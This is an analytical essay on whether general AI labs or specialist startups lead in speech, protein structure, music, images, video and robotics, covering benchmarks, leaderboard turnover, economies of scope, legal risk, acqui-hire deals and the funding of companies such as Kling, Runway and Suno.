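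Google's system could unscrew a light bulb 92 percent of the time, but could tie a rubbish bag only 44 percent of the time and seal a ziplock bag 40 percent, according to The Next Web's *Google DeepMind’s Gemini Robotics 2 controls whole humanoids* (2026). The robots also moved slowly and paused to work out actions that people do without thinking.

On 10 November Google released Gemini Robotics 2.5, which Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, calls its most capable model of this kind. Google tested it on more than 200 tasks, including serving food with tongs and tying a bow on a gift box. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) lists some of the gains over the earlier model:

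- closing the lid of a toolbox: from 0 to 93 percent
- taking a hanging cup down and putting it on a table: from 29 to 75 percent
- sweeping rubbish into a dustpan with a brush: from 0 to 52 percent

Google's headline figure was a relative improvement of 30 to 100 percent, depending on the type of task. This must be a range of averages, because one individual result, a rise from 29 to 75 percent, is a relative gain of about 160 percent. The old model scored zero on some simple chores, which were impossible until recently.

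Google also tested the model on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. An Apptronik humanoid picked metal brackets from a bin and placed them in containers in the order the line needed, with a 96 percent success rate. One Gemini model tracked the overall job and the other moved the arms and hands. According to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), Google did not disclose the number of attempts, the trial's length or whether the robot kept up with the line.

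The 96 percent success rate is hard to interpret without the number of attempts. If the robot succeeded 24 times out of 25, its true success rate could plausibly be from about 80 to 99 percent. If it succeeded 960 times out of 1,000, the range narrows to about 95 to 97 percent. Even a true rate of 96 percent may be too low for a factory. If that is the rate for each bracket and a car needs ten, about a third of the cars would have at least one mistake (1 − 0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.34).

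Alongside the model, Google released an open test with hundreds of prompts that disguise dangerous requests to a robot as normal ones. Gemini 4 Argon, a general model, resisted 99.5 percent of them, and Gemini Robotics ER 2, the planning model from July, resisted 82 percent. 凤凰网 points out that the higher score is not for Gemini Robotics 2.5, the model that moves the robot.

Few people outside Google can check these results. Developers can use the planning model, but Google limited the models that control movement to early-access partners, according to The Robot Report's *Google DeepMind says Gemini Robotics 2 enables full body control* (2026). On 1 December, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* page still directed other would-be testers to a waiting list.

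### NVIDIA and the Chinese labs

NVIDIA released GR00T N1 with open weights in March 2025, mainly for humanoids. Like Helix, it pairs a slow vision-language model with a fast network for movement. To make up for scarce robot data, NVIDIA generated 780,000 simulated demonstrations in 11 hours, equal to about 6,500 hours of human work, and reported that adding them to the real data improved performance by 40 percent. On a real humanoid, GR00T N1 succeeded in about 77 percent of attempts, compared with 46 percent for an older method that learned each task from scratch. NVIDIA earns its money from chips, so it gains when robot startups use its free models.

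Several Chinese general labs have also built models for robots. *PhysBrain 1.5*, a 2026 paper on a robot model, cites Alibaba's Qwen-VLA, which is meant to work across many tasks and robot bodies, and Tencent's Hy-Embodied. OpenAI ended its robotics work in 2021 but was building models for robots again by the summer of 2026, according to The Next Web.

### Why video companies are interested

A model that can generate a believable video of a cup falling off a table has learned something about how cups fall. Robot developers use such models in two ways. They can generate artificial footage of robots at work, for training or for testing a robot's control software without a real robot. Or they can build a world-action model, which predicts both the next moments of video and the movements that would produce them. DYNA-2 is a world-action model, and NVIDIA researchers built another by retraining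 Wan, Alibaba's open video generator, to control a robot arm.

Runway, a video startup, entered robotics in December 2025 with GWM-1, a model that simulates how a scene responds to actions. Its robotics version offers customers artificial training footage and simulated tests. When OpenAI closed Sora, it said the product's researchers would work on robotics next.

Leading video generators still get simple physics wrong, as the Newton's cradle test showed, so a robot trained or tested in a world generated by one could learn the same mistakes. Runway also has no robots of its own, so it depends on partners to check whether its simulated results hold in reality.

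### Why nobody can name the leader

Robot models are harder to compare than chatbots, which can be tested side by side in two browser windows. A comparison requires the same robot, the same room and the same objects in the same places, and someone to put everything back after each attempt. Most developers instead test their models on their own robots, on tasks they chose, against their own earlier versions. Gemini Robotics 2 tied knots with a five-fingered hand that has 22 joints, whereas many of its rivals use two-fingered grippers, so when a robot fails to tie a bag, the cause could be either the hand or the model.

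Developers also differ in how much help they give the model. A success rate after 200 demonstrations of the same task measures something quite different from a success rate on a first attempt, and developers do not always make clear which one they are reporting. Videos add little evidence, because developers choose which attempts to show and sometimes speed up the footage. One customer video in Physical Intelligence's October announcement plays at double speed, though the company labels it.

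The best attempt at a neutral comparison is *RoboArena* (2025), which borrows its method from chatbot arenas. Evaluators at different institutions, all using the same kind of robot arm, each set up a scene, write an instruction and have two models try it. Without knowing which model is which, they record which did better. The organisers ranked seven models from more than 600 of these paired tests and found that the ranking was more accurate than one from a conventional test at a single site. A version of Physical Intelligence's π0 came first.

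The study is weak evidence that Physical Intelligence is the leader. Its seven models did not include Gemini Robotics, Helix or GEN-0, which their developers had not released. Seven models make 21 possible pairs, so the 600 tests averaged only about 29 per pair, and the result for any one pair could be off by about 18 percentage points. The study was also not fully independent, because Chelsea Finn and Sergey Levine, two of Physical Intelligence's founders, co-wrote it.

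RoboChallenge, which the Chinese robotics startup Dexmal launched with Hugging Face in October 2025, instead uses 30 fixed tabletop tasks. Developers' models control the organisers' robots over the internet and attempt each task ten times. The early leader, π0.5, succeeded in 128 of its 300 attempts, or 43 percent. In January 2026 a model from another Chinese startup, Spirit AI, passed it with 151, or 50 percent. With 300 attempts each, the gap is just within the margin of error.

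## Counting the firsts, and why the lead changes hands

General labs gave the first demonstration in all six fields, but they were the first to reach the public in only one, and in late 2026 they lead in two. The speech row below covers only reading text aloud, because transcription and conversation have their own histories. Where "by" comes before a year, an earlier ranking may have had a different leader.

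| Field | First demonstration | First public use | First independent lead | Leader in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | WaveNet, 2016 (general lab) | WaveNet in Google Assistant, 2017 (general lab) | Inworld's voice model, by 2025 (startup) | Eleven v4 (startup) |
| Protein structure | AlphaFold 2, 2020 (general lab) | RoseTTAFold, 2021 (university) | AlphaFold 2, 2020 (general lab) | EnsembleFold (university and public computing centre) |
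| Music | Jukebox, 2020 (general lab) | Suno, 2023 (startup) | Suno, by 2026 (startup) | Suno v6 (startup) |
| Images | DALL-E, 2021 (general lab) | Midjourney, 2022 (startup) | Midjourney v6, 2024 (startup) | GPT Image 2.5 (general lab) |
| Video | Make-A-Video, 2022 (general lab) | Runway's Gen-1, 2023 (startup) | Seedance, by 2025 (general lab) | Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash (general lab) |
| Robots | RT-2, 2023 (general lab) | OpenVLA, 2024 (university) | π0.5, 2025 (startup) | Unknown |

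Startups brought music, image and video generation to the public, and universities did the same for protein structure prediction and robotics. The median wait between demonstration and public use was about a year. It was 5 months in video, about half a year in protein structure, 11 months in robotics, a year in speech, 18 months in images and more than three years in music.

Of the six systems in the first column, only RT-2 had a general model at its core. The other five were narrow models from companies that also worked on other things. In late 2026, the general labs lead in two areas, images and video, both with general models. The video lead is less secure, because Sand.ai, a startup, tied for first on Artificial Analysis' image-to-video list in late November.

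Two entries in the first column are disputable. Tsinghua University published CogVideo before Meta announced Make-A-Video, although Meta's clips were better. If the speech row tracked voice cloning, the first demonstration would go to the startup Lyrebird in 2017 and the first public use to ElevenLabs in 2023. With both changes, general labs would have four of the six first demonstrations and none of the first public releases. A row for transcription would favour general labs, since OpenAI released Whisper and Alibaba now leads.

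### How the categories affect the count

No company in the table is a platform company as defined at the start, so the count is the same whether Kuaishou and Kunlun Tech are classed as general labs or specialists. Kuaishou would enter the table only if the public-use test for video required output as good as Sora's 2024 demonstration, a standard its Kling model was the first to meet.

How the larger companies are classified matters more. ByteDance, Google and Meta also run huge media platforms, so a strict reader could call them platform companies rather than general labs. The next table counts the general labs' firsts, out of six, under different rules.

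| Rule | First demonstration | First public use | First independent lead | Leader in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Categories as in the first table | 6 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Kling replaces Gen-1, and platform companies count as general labs | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| ByteDance counts as a specialist | 6 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| ByteDance, Google and Meta count as specialists | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last row is hard to defend, because DeepMind worked on speech, proteins and board games in the same few years, and nobody would call it a specialist in any of them. But the row does show that Google alone accounts for three of the six first demonstrations.

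### What six cases can prove

If general labs and everyone else had equal chances in each field, general labs would make all six first demonstrations one time in 64. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the size of their advantage is very uncertain. The exact 95 percent interval for six successes out of six runs from 54 to 100 percent. Startups were first to public use in three of the six fields, and the interval for that rate is 12 to 88 percent, which rules out very little.

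Even those intervals are too narrow, because the rows are not independent. Transformers and diffusion spread from one field to the next, and so did people. The founders of Udio and several founders of Physical Intelligence came from Google. The choice of fields also matters, because all six attracted both large labs and startups. A field where a startup was first and the general labs never followed would probably not be on the list.

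An explanation that conflicts with several of the six cases is wrong or incomplete, but one that fits all six has only weak support because there are so few cases.

### The newest model usually leads

Staggered release dates can explain much of the turnover in first place. Suppose five equally good developers each release a model every six months, and each new model is a little better than all the earlier ones. A new model then takes first place about every five weeks, so the lead changes hands ten times a year even though no developer has an advantage.

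Video has come close to this. Activant Capital quotes the founder of Fal, a company that hosts video models, as putting the half-life of a top-five place at roughly 30 days through mid-2025. A developer that stops releasing models falls behind quickly, even if its old model is as good as ever. In March 2026, just before OpenAI announced Sora's closing, its best video entry on Arena ranked fourth with 1,367 points. In early September its best entry still had 1,367 points but ranked eleventh, behind ten newer models, and voters would have chosen Google's leading model over it 70 percent of the time.

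The lead among language models changes hands in the same way. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, an economic study of the market for large AI models, noted that OpenAI had repeatedly released an update shortly after a rival took first place on the LMSYS leaderboard, the forerunner of Arena. On 7 September 2026, IT之家 reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led Arena's general board with 1,507 points. Ten weeks later, it reported that Google's new Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,526.

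A lead that lasts through several rounds of releases needs explaining. Startups led in images for most of 2023 and 2024, and general labs have led since. In songs, Google had still not caught Suno nine months after putting Lyria in the Gemini app.

### When one model is cheaper than several

Economies of scope are the usual argument for expecting general labs to win. They exist when one company can make two products for less than two companies would spend making one each. If C(a, b) is the cost of making amounts a and b of the two products together, the condition is

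C(a, b) < C(a, 0) + C(0, b)

Korinek and Vipra divide the cost of a large model into a large fixed cost for the initial training, a smaller fixed cost for adapting the model to each use, and a low cost each time somebody runs it. A lab pays for the initial training once, however many fields it enters. The following invented figures show how this saves money.

| Field | Built alone | Added to the language model | Saving |
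|---|---|---|---|
| Language | $100 million | – | – |
| Images | $40 million | $15 million | $25 million |
| Speech | $20 million | $12 million | $8 million |
| Robots | $50 million | $44 million | $6 million |

Four separate companies would spend $210 million. One lab would spend 100 + 15 + 12 + 44 = $171 million, so economies of scope would save $39 million. That saving depends on the lab needing the language model anyway. A company that wanted only images, speech and robots would pay $110 million for three narrow models, so it would be foolish to spend $171 million on the general approach.

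The saving also varies by field. It is large in images, where the language model already contains much of what an image model needs to know, and small in robotics, where most of the money goes on recording robots at work and the language model has no such recordings.

Early image generators were cheap enough that sharing costs with a language model did not matter, so startups could enter the field without one. Stable Diffusion cost about $600,000 to train in 2022, by its backer's account, while Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate of $130 million for the computing that trained Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023. The argument from scope began to fit the images row only in 2025, when users could see that a model with a language model's knowledge produced better images.

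Running costs can cancel the saving. Transcribing 1,000 minutes of audio costs $15.33 more with Gemini 3.1 Pro than with Alibaba's narrow model. If prices are a fair guide to costs, the $8 million saved on speech in the example would be gone after about 520 million minutes, or 52 minutes for each of ten million people. For a service that handles a lot of audio, the narrow model is cheaper, and it is also more accurate. The price difference was similar for images, where GPT Image 2.5 cost up to seven times as much per picture as the fast models from Black Forest Labs. The general models led anyway, so users must have valued what the language model added.

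### Why scale has not produced a single winner

High fixed costs and low running costs usually favour a few large producers. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), an early version of Korinek and Vipra's study, described a tendency towards natural monopoly, a market that one producer can serve more cheaply than several. At the time, GPT-4 was well ahead of other models.

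Just over a year later, 16 labs had models that ranked above the original GPT-4. xAI had reached third place 17 months after its founding, which Korinek and Vipra took as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough could still enter. Prices had fallen so far that the leading labs barely covered their running costs. Korinek and Vipra still thought that economies of scale and scope might concentrate the market later. Spending was already more concentrated than ability, with ChatGPT and Microsoft's products built on OpenAI's models taking 69 percent of spending on generative AI at the end of 2023.

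The top models have become even closer in ability. In November 2024, 50 points separated the best models of the three leading developers, OpenAI, Google and xAI, so voters would have preferred the first to the third 57 percent of the time. In mid-November 2026, IT之家 listed Google at 1,526, Meta at 1,511 and Anthropic at 1,507, a 19-point spread that lowers that preference to 53 percent. Moonshot's Kimi K3, the highest-placed Chinese model, was 39 points behind Google's, so it would still win more than four in ten votes against it. The comparison is rough because the voters and their prompts have changed in two years, but it shows no sign of a monopoly forming.

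Korinek and Vipra wrote mainly about language models. If their reasoning carries over to other fields, general labs as a group should lead wherever there are economies of scope, and the lead should pass among them. Images fit this well, as seven large developers held the first 21 places on Artificial Analysis' list in September.

### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who helped found reinforcement learning, made a different case for general methods in his short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that researchers keep building their own knowledge of a problem into their systems. This is satisfying and helps at first, but progress then stalls, and simpler methods that can use more computation overtake these systems. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In chess, programs that searched deeply beat programs written to imitate how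 masters think.

Several rows fit this pattern. Baidu's Deep Speech replaced a chain of hand-tuned parts with one network trained on a lot of audio. Image generators that relied on a small text model to process the prompt were overtaken by large language models trained to generate images.

Protein structure prediction fits Sutton's bitter lesson badly. AlphaFold 2 had geometry built into it and searched for related sequences, which biologists had long known to be informative. Meta's ESMFold used a language model instead of the search, which brought it closer to Sutton's ideal, but it was less accurate. Defenders of the bitter lesson may be right that ESMFold only needed to be bigger, but Sutton sets no deadline, so almost any specialist lead can count as temporary.

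Sutton's lesson is also about methods, not the companies in the table, and a startup can use a general method. Sand.ai's MAGI-2 makes only video but has 480 billion parameters, and Suno's models probably owe more to the number of songs they were trained on than to any theory of harmony. Sutton's claim implies a victory for general labs only if they can also spend more on computing than specialists can.

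In the figures that Korinek and Vipra collected, the computation used to train the largest models grew about 4.1-fold a year over 15 years, while spending on it grew about 3.1-fold a year. Cheaper chips account for the remaining factor of about 1.33 a year. At these rates, the biggest spenders could afford a method that needs 100 times today's computation in a little over three years, while a company with a flat budget would wait about 16. The two growth rates come from different estimates, so the 16-year figure could easily be off by several years. Even so, most of the extra computation that Sutton was counting on has to be bought, and a specialist gets it only if investors keep paying.

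### Data and feedback that rivals lack

Specialists can argue that they have data that money doesn't quickly buy. In music, it is the record of which of two songs each user kept. If a quarter of Suno's two million subscribers each made one song on a given day, Suno would collect half a million choices, more than the 420,893 votes LMArena reported for its whole text-to-video board on 12 May 2026. Physical Intelligence and Generalist have recordings of robots or of people at work that no general lab can copy from the web.

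The reply works only when the private supply of data is large and hard to replace. Activant Capital describes two failures in film. Lionsgate licensed its library to Runway in 2024 for a custom model, and the project was reportedly failing within a year. One studio's library is tiny beside the internet, so a model trained on it alone tends to reproduce existing scenes, and a larger model adjusted to fit it either ignores or memorises the films. The startup Moonvalley trained its Marey model only on licensed footage, about a fifth of what its competitors could use. In June 2026 it joined forces with Reka, another AI company, and moved its research team towards robotics and simulation. Activant invests in this market, so its explanations of the two failures should be treated with some caution.

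Private data helps large companies at least as often. Korinek and Vipra expected it to favour these companies because they control much of what people produce online. Stratechery's *Checking In on AI and the Big Five*, a 2025 analysis of the largest technology companies, called data perhaps Google's most important advantage and argued that Google's Veo had no peer in video because it could learn from YouTube. But within months ByteDance was ahead of Google on one leaderboard, and Alibaba, which has no comparable video library, later passed Google too.

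Computation can also replace some data. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that 70 percent of GPT-5's training data would be synthetic, meaning produced by other models or simulators, and NVIDIA has used simulated demonstrations to train robots. Where synthetic data works well, private recordings lose much of their value. It doesn't yet work well for folding a towel, which may be why the robot startups are still spending so much on recordings. Measured protein structures were already in a public archive, so universities could rebuild AlphaFold 2, and one of them now leads.

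*There is no God Tier video model* (Moore, 2025), written for the investment firm a16z, makes the related argument that video has no single kind of quality, so many specialists can each be best at something. Moore's examples were Veo 3 for physics and synchronised speech, Sora 2 for writing a funny scene from a short prompt, Alibaba's Wan for custom styles, Grok for animation and Hedra for long clips of talking characters. She is probably right that models have different strengths. But only Hedra came from a startup and the other four came from general labs, so video models can specialise without leaving any more room for specialist companies.

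### Chips have other uses

A lab may be able to lead a field but choose not to because of opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative use of its resources. Suppose a chip costs $2 an hour to rent and earns $3 an hour making video or $6 an hour writing code. A video startup makes a profit of $1 an hour and stays in business. A general lab with plenty of chips would do both. But if it can't get more chips, each hour it spends on video costs it $3 in lost sales, so it should leave video even though video is profitable.

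OpenAI's leaders reasoned much like this about Sora. When the company announced it was closing the app, Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that all the leading AI companies were short of processing power for research and for customers. The same day, chief executive Sam Altman handed oversight of safety and security to colleagues to focus on raising money and securing data centres and chips. The closing also ended OpenAI's deal with Disney before any money changed hands.

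Greg Brockman linked the computing shortage to economies of scope. In Big Technology's interview *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, he said that spoken conversation was part of the company's main line of models. "It's all one model", he said, with small changes. He argued that two separate lines are very hard to sustain when computing is limited. According to The Decoder, he put Sora on "a different branch of the tech tree". That would explain why OpenAI kept its image generator, which grew out of its language models, and dropped Sora, a video model that was close to first place.

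Whether video belongs on a separate branch depends on how a company designs its models. Google put video into its Gemini family a few months later and took the lead with it. Google also has its own chips, and Stratechery rated its infrastructure the best of the five largest technology companies. It has competed in all six fields and left none of them. OpenAI has no music product, left video, and closed its robotics team in 2021 before returning to the field. Anthropic doesn't appear in the table. Of these three labs, the one with the most computing power of its own competes in the most fields, which fits the argument, but three companies are a small sample.

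Chip shortages hurt startups too. Pika, a video startup, reportedly spends over 60 percent of its funding on computing, according to Activant Capital, and it has to compete with far richer buyers for scarce chips. Startups gain from a shortage only if it drives a general lab out of their field.

Korinek and Vipra add that researchers prefer to work where the computing power is, so talent should collect in the general labs. That probably helps explain why those labs swept the first demonstrations. It explains less about what came next, because some of the researchers behind those firsts left to found startups in the same fields.

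### Lawsuits and the size of the defendant

Legal risk falls more heavily on a rich company than on a poor one, because a company can lose no more than it is worth. Suppose there is a one in ten chance of a $9 billion judgment, roughly the theoretical maximum in the newer of the record labels' suits against Suno. Google's expected loss would be $900 million. A startup worth $500 million would go bankrupt before paying it all, so its expected loss would be only $50 million. The startup therefore has far more reason to take the risk, even if both companies have the same prospects in court.

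By the same reasoning, a startup will grow more careful as it becomes more valuable. Suno was worth $5.4 billion by June 2026, which raises its expected loss in the example to $540 million. By that autumn it had signed licences with several rights holders.

Google's decisions to hold back Imagen and MusicLM fit the argument, as does the wait of more than three years in music. But the general labs were less careful than it implies. OpenAI trained Jukebox on scraped songs, and in December 2025 a group of YouTubers sued ByteDance and Meta, alleging that the companies had evaded YouTube's protections to copy millions of videos.

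Legal exposure can lengthen the gap between demonstration and release, but in protein structure and robotics the gap exists without it. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on a public archive and on its own predictions, and Google recorded its own robots, so copyright was hardly an issue in either field. A university still released the first usable system in both. General labs evidently have other reasons to be slow, such as wanting to keep a method to themselves while they build a business on it, which is the kind of reason DeepMind gave for limiting access to AlphaFold 3.

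### Arrow's incumbent, and the reply

In 1962, the economist Kenneth Arrow gave a reason why an established company might not want to innovate, even with unlimited chips and no lawsuits. If its old product earns $100 million a year, and a new one would earn $130 million but make the old one worthless, the company gains only $30 million a year by introducing it. An outsider with no old product gains the full $130 million. Economists call this the replacement effect, because part of the incumbent's new profit replaces profit it already had.

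Richard Gilbert and David Newbery answered in 1982 that Arrow's incumbent makes the wrong comparison. If it doesn't introduce the product, somebody else will, and it will no longer earn $100 million. Suppose the two companies then compete, and the incumbent earns $50 million and the newcomer $60 million. The incumbent would earn $130 million by introducing the product first, $80 million more than if the newcomer did. The newcomer would gain $60 million by being first, so the incumbent should be willing to outspend it.

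The result does not depend on these particular numbers. Let M be what one company earns if it has the market to itself, and let I and N be what the incumbent and the newcomer earn if they compete. Competition pushes prices down, so the two together earn no more than M:

M ≥ I + N, and therefore M − I ≥ N

The left side of the second inequality is what the incumbent stands to lose, and the right side is what the newcomer stands to gain.

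Jennifer Reinganum showed a year later that the answer depends on whether the winner is known in advance. When an invention might come at any time, an incumbent with a profitable product has less reason to hurry than a newcomer without one, and the newcomer invests more if the advance is big enough. Progress in AI is closer to Reinganum's uncertain race than to Gilbert and Newbery's auction.

The best example of a threatened incumbent is Google, which is outside the six fields. Stratechery judged that chatbots endanger its search business, which earns its money from advertisements beside the results. Google's researchers had invented the transformer, the design behind those chatbots, but OpenAI took the lead with it. Arrow's effect could explain that. Korinek and Vipra say instead that Google was caught by surprise, in which case it did not hold back to protect its search profits.

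The replacement effect is weak in the six fields. No general lab had profits to lose from an existing music or video generator, and Google's stock voices were a small part of its business. Developers that did have products to protect replaced them quickly. OpenAI put a new image generator in ChatGPT in place of DALL-E 3, and Suno retired every earlier model when it launched v6. Gilbert and Newbery would expect this of companies with rivals close behind. But all three economists' models have one incumbent and one newcomer, which is quite different from a field with a dozen strong developers.

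### When a field should be absorbed

The arguments that survive the table suggest four conditions. General models should match or beat the specialists when:

- good results depend on knowledge that a language model already has, such as spelling, layout or what a complicated request means
- the training data is public, for sale or easy to simulate, so that no specialist has a large private supply
- the field can share a model with the lab's main products, so that it takes few extra chips to train and not too many to run
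- the legal risk is small, or the lab can buy licences on the same terms as the specialists

Images met the first three conditions by 2025, and the general labs took over. Legal risk remained, but it had not stopped them from training on web images before. Video meets the first condition when users want to edit by conversation, and the third only for a lab that builds video into its general model, so one would expect the field to be contested. Robotics does not meet the second condition. Protein structure does not meet the first, because knowing English, or even textbook biology, is little help in placing thousands of atoms. Reading text aloud requires some understanding of the text, but people use it so much that a general model's running costs are a serious disadvantage.

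Live conversation fits worst. It depends on broad knowledge more than any other speech skill does, and the general labs have been working on it since 2024, yet Phonic, a startup, leads the main index. A new release may end that lead, since Phonic and Google are probably tied in blind votes. If startups still lead in a year, the first condition is less important than it looks.

These conditions come from the same six histories, so fitting those histories better would not prove much, but new cases would test them. If a general model takes first place in transcription while still costing several times as much as the narrow models, running costs matter less than the third condition implies. If robots trained mostly in simulation overtake those whose developers paid for a million hours of recordings, the second condition will be met and robotics should be absorbed soon afterwards. Music may give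 the clearest result, because Warner and other rights holders now sell licences, so Google or OpenAI could buy much the same catalogue as Suno. If one of them does and still trails Suno a year later, Suno's remaining advantage will be what it has learned from its users.

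## What becomes of specialist firms

In a takeover, a large company gains control of a small one or hires away its key people. Absorption concerns models rather than companies, and a takeover and absorption can each happen without the other.

| | The firm stayed independent | A large company took the firm or its key staff |
|---|---|---|
| General models lead the field | Midjourney (images) | Hume AI (spoken conversation) |
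| General models do not lead | ElevenLabs (reading text aloud) | PlayAI (reading text aloud), Covariant (warehouse robots) |

In video, a firm's funding has been only loosely tied to its ranking. In November 2026, Google took first place on both of Arena's video leaderboards, six days after investors finished paying for a minority stake in Kling at a valuation of about $18 billion. Kuaishou kept control of Kling.

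### Outright purchase

Meta bought two voice startups in the summer of 2025. It confirmed in July that it had acquired PlayAI, which made software for reading text aloud and copying voices. In August it acquired WaveForms, a startup less than a year old that had raised $40 million. Alexis Conneau had co-founded WaveForms after working on GPT-4o's voice at OpenAI. Meta did not disclose either price.

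In robotics, Amazon bought the New York startup Fauna Robotics in March 2026, less than two months after Fauna introduced Sprout, a humanoid about 3.5 feet tall for homes and schools. Fortune (2026) reported that Fauna's founders and employees would join Amazon and the companies did not disclose the terms. Amazon already had more than a million warehouse robots, so it was buying a design and a team for a different market.

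Without prices, it is hard to tell whether a buyer wanted the technology or the people. A second kind of deal separates the two.

### Hiring the staff and licensing the models

In a licence-and-hire deal, a large company hires a startup's leaders and pays to use its models, but the startup continues as a separate company. Amazon made such a deal at the end of August 2024 with Covariant, a Californian startup whose models let warehouse robots pick up unfamiliar objects. Amazon announced that it would receive a non-exclusive licence to the models and hire the founders, Pieter Abbeel, Peter Chen and Rocky Duan, along with a group of researchers. GeekWire reported that about a quarter of Covariant's staff moved, which would be roughly 40 of more than 160 people. Investors had reportedly valued Covariant at $625 million, but Amazon did not disclose what it paid.

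Covariant could still sell its models to others, though it had lost the people best placed to improve them. A whistleblower told regulators that Amazon had illegally disguised an acquisition, according to Newsmax's *Whistleblower* (2025), summarising a *Washington Post* investigation. Amazon replied that its licence left Covariant free to make other deals.

Google used the same method in voice AI. In January 2026 Google DeepMind agreed to license technology from Hume AI, a startup known for voice models that respond to emotion, and to hire its chief executive, Alan Cowen, and several of its top engineers. PYMNTS's *Google Recruits Hume CEO Alan Cowen to Bolster Voice AI Efforts*, which cites WIRED, gives no price.

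The Covariant deal followed a pattern set by earlier deals in language models. SiliconANGLE (2024) compared it with one that Google had made weeks earlier with the chatbot developer Character.AI, and with an earlier one by Microsoft. Such deals can be large. SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026) describes a proposed deal with Mechanize, a company outside the six fields that builds virtual environments for training AI.

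### What merger authorities have said

American law requires companies to notify the authorities before a large purchase of shares or assets. An exclusive licence counts as an asset, but a non-exclusive licence generally does not, and neither does hiring people. Amazon could therefore hire Covariant's founders and take a non-exclusive licence to its models without filing the notice that a purchase of that size would normally require.

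Britain's Competition and Markets Authority has given the clearest ruling on whether hiring a startup's staff and licensing its technology count as a merger. In March 2024, Microsoft hired nearly all the staff of Inflection, a chatbot startup, and took a non-exclusive licence to its technology. The authority decided that September that the team, its know-how and the licence together amounted to a business, so it could review the deal as a merger. It then cleared the deal because Inflection had too few British users for its loss to harm competition much.

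The European Commission also considered the Inflection deal a merger, but it dropped the case that month. Seven member states had asked it to investigate, and they withdrew their requests after the EU's highest court ruled that national authorities could not refer deals they had no power to review themselves. Germany's cartel office also concluded in November 2024 that the deal was a merger, but found that Inflection did too little business in Germany for the law to apply.

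In January 2026, US Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said the agency was starting to look at whether companies use such deals to avoid merger review.

Under the European decisions, a deal with a specialist startup may count as a merger and still fall below the threshold for mandatory review, because a startup can have an important model and almost no sales.

### Rivals as shareholders

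On 30 October 2026 Kuaishou announced that investors had paid 19.8 billion yuan (about $2.9 billion) for new shares in Kling. 李 (2026), in *198亿到账！AI视频最大单笔融资诞生*, lists the resulting stakes:

| Shareholder | Share of equity | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| Kuaishou, through a subsidiary | 66.68% | 52.45% |
| Gai Kun, Kling's chief executive | 3.02% | 23.72% |
| Alibaba | 1.38% | 1.09% |
| Tencent | 0.56% | 0.44% |
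| Baidu | 0.28% | 0.22% |

Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together hold 2.22 percent of Kling, worth about $400 million at the $18 billion valuation. They have no control over it, and it competes with Alibaba's Wan and HappyHorse and with Tencent's video model. The other investors include state funds and entertainment companies (Jiang, 2026, *Kuaishou files for US$3 billion Kling AI funding round in Hong Kong*).

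The investment is partly a loan. If Kling has not listed on a stock exchange by 30 October 2031, investors can demand their money back with simple interest of 8 percent a year, according to 界面新闻's *估值180亿美元！快手可灵AI融资30亿美元，腾讯阿里等加持* (2026). Five years of interest would raise the 19.8 billion yuan to about 27.7 billion. Kuaishou also promised not to control another company whose main business is video generation for at least five years, so it cannot move its best work to another such company.

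Kling would struggle to pay that sum today. It lost 1.9 billion yuan in 2025 on revenue of about 1.1 billion, and its debts exceeded its assets, according to 虎嗅's *腾讯、阿里、百度历史性同台，快手可灵AI完成30亿美元融资* (2026). Its sales have grown quickly since, and by March 2026 its annual recurring revenue (roughly the latest month's revenue times twelve) was close to $500 million.

Kling's growth may have slowed after March. Its yearly rate of $500 million that month is about 284 million yuan a month at the exchange rate in Kuaishou's announcement. Revenue for April to June was a little over 850 million yuan, or about 283 million a month, so the average month was no better than March. Companies can count subscription income as recurring before they book it as revenue, so the real slowdown may have been milder.

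In July, Alibaba also led funding rounds for Shengshu, which makes the Vidu video models, and AISphere, which develops PixVerse, according to Xinhua's *融资密集落地 AI视频大模型竞速商业化* (2026). It therefore owns part of at least three companies whose models compete with its own. It probably wants a return whichever of them succeeds, and cloud computing customers in the meantime.

Google's parent, Alphabet, similarly took a stake in Physical Intelligence, a robotics startup that several Google roboticists had left to found, when its growth fund, CapitalG, led a $600 million round in November 2025. The round valued the startup at $5.6 billion.

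### Selling other companies' models

Runway has lost the lead it briefly held in video, and its business now depends much less on having the best model. Ten of the 13 entries in Runway's *Product Updates & Changelog* for 1 to 20 November 2026 are about models from other developers, including Google, OpenAI, ByteDance, Kuaishou and the image startup Ideogram. No entry since mid-September announces a new Runway video model.

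Runway added Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash five days after Google released it. Runway's customers can therefore use the top-ranked video model even though a competitor made it. Runway adds tools for working with the model, such as shared projects, an assistant that plans advertisements, and software that publishes them on Google, Meta and TikTok. Its tools also work inside ChatGPT and Claude, so it depends on general labs for some of its customers as well as for models.

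A company that resells other developers' models has to pay them and can lose customers to them, but its business can still be large. Magnific, a Spanish company that offers image and video models from many developers, has passed $300 million in annual recurring revenue, according to *Magnific passes $300M ARR, eyes $1bn and its first outside funding* (Constantin, 2026). Suno earns about as much from music models it built itself.

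Runway has also moved into robotics, as has Moonvalley, another video startup.

### Growing alone

| Company | Yearly revenue rate | Latest valuation | Valuation ÷ revenue | Leads its field in late 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | $700 million | $22 billion | 31 | Yes, in reading text aloud |
| Kling | About $500 million | $18 billion | 36 | No |
| Midjourney | About $500 million | No outside investors | – | No |
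| Suno | Over $300 million | $5.4 billion | 18 | Yes, in songs with vocals |

The revenue figures come from different months of 2026, and Kling is in the table for comparison, since Kuaishou controls it.

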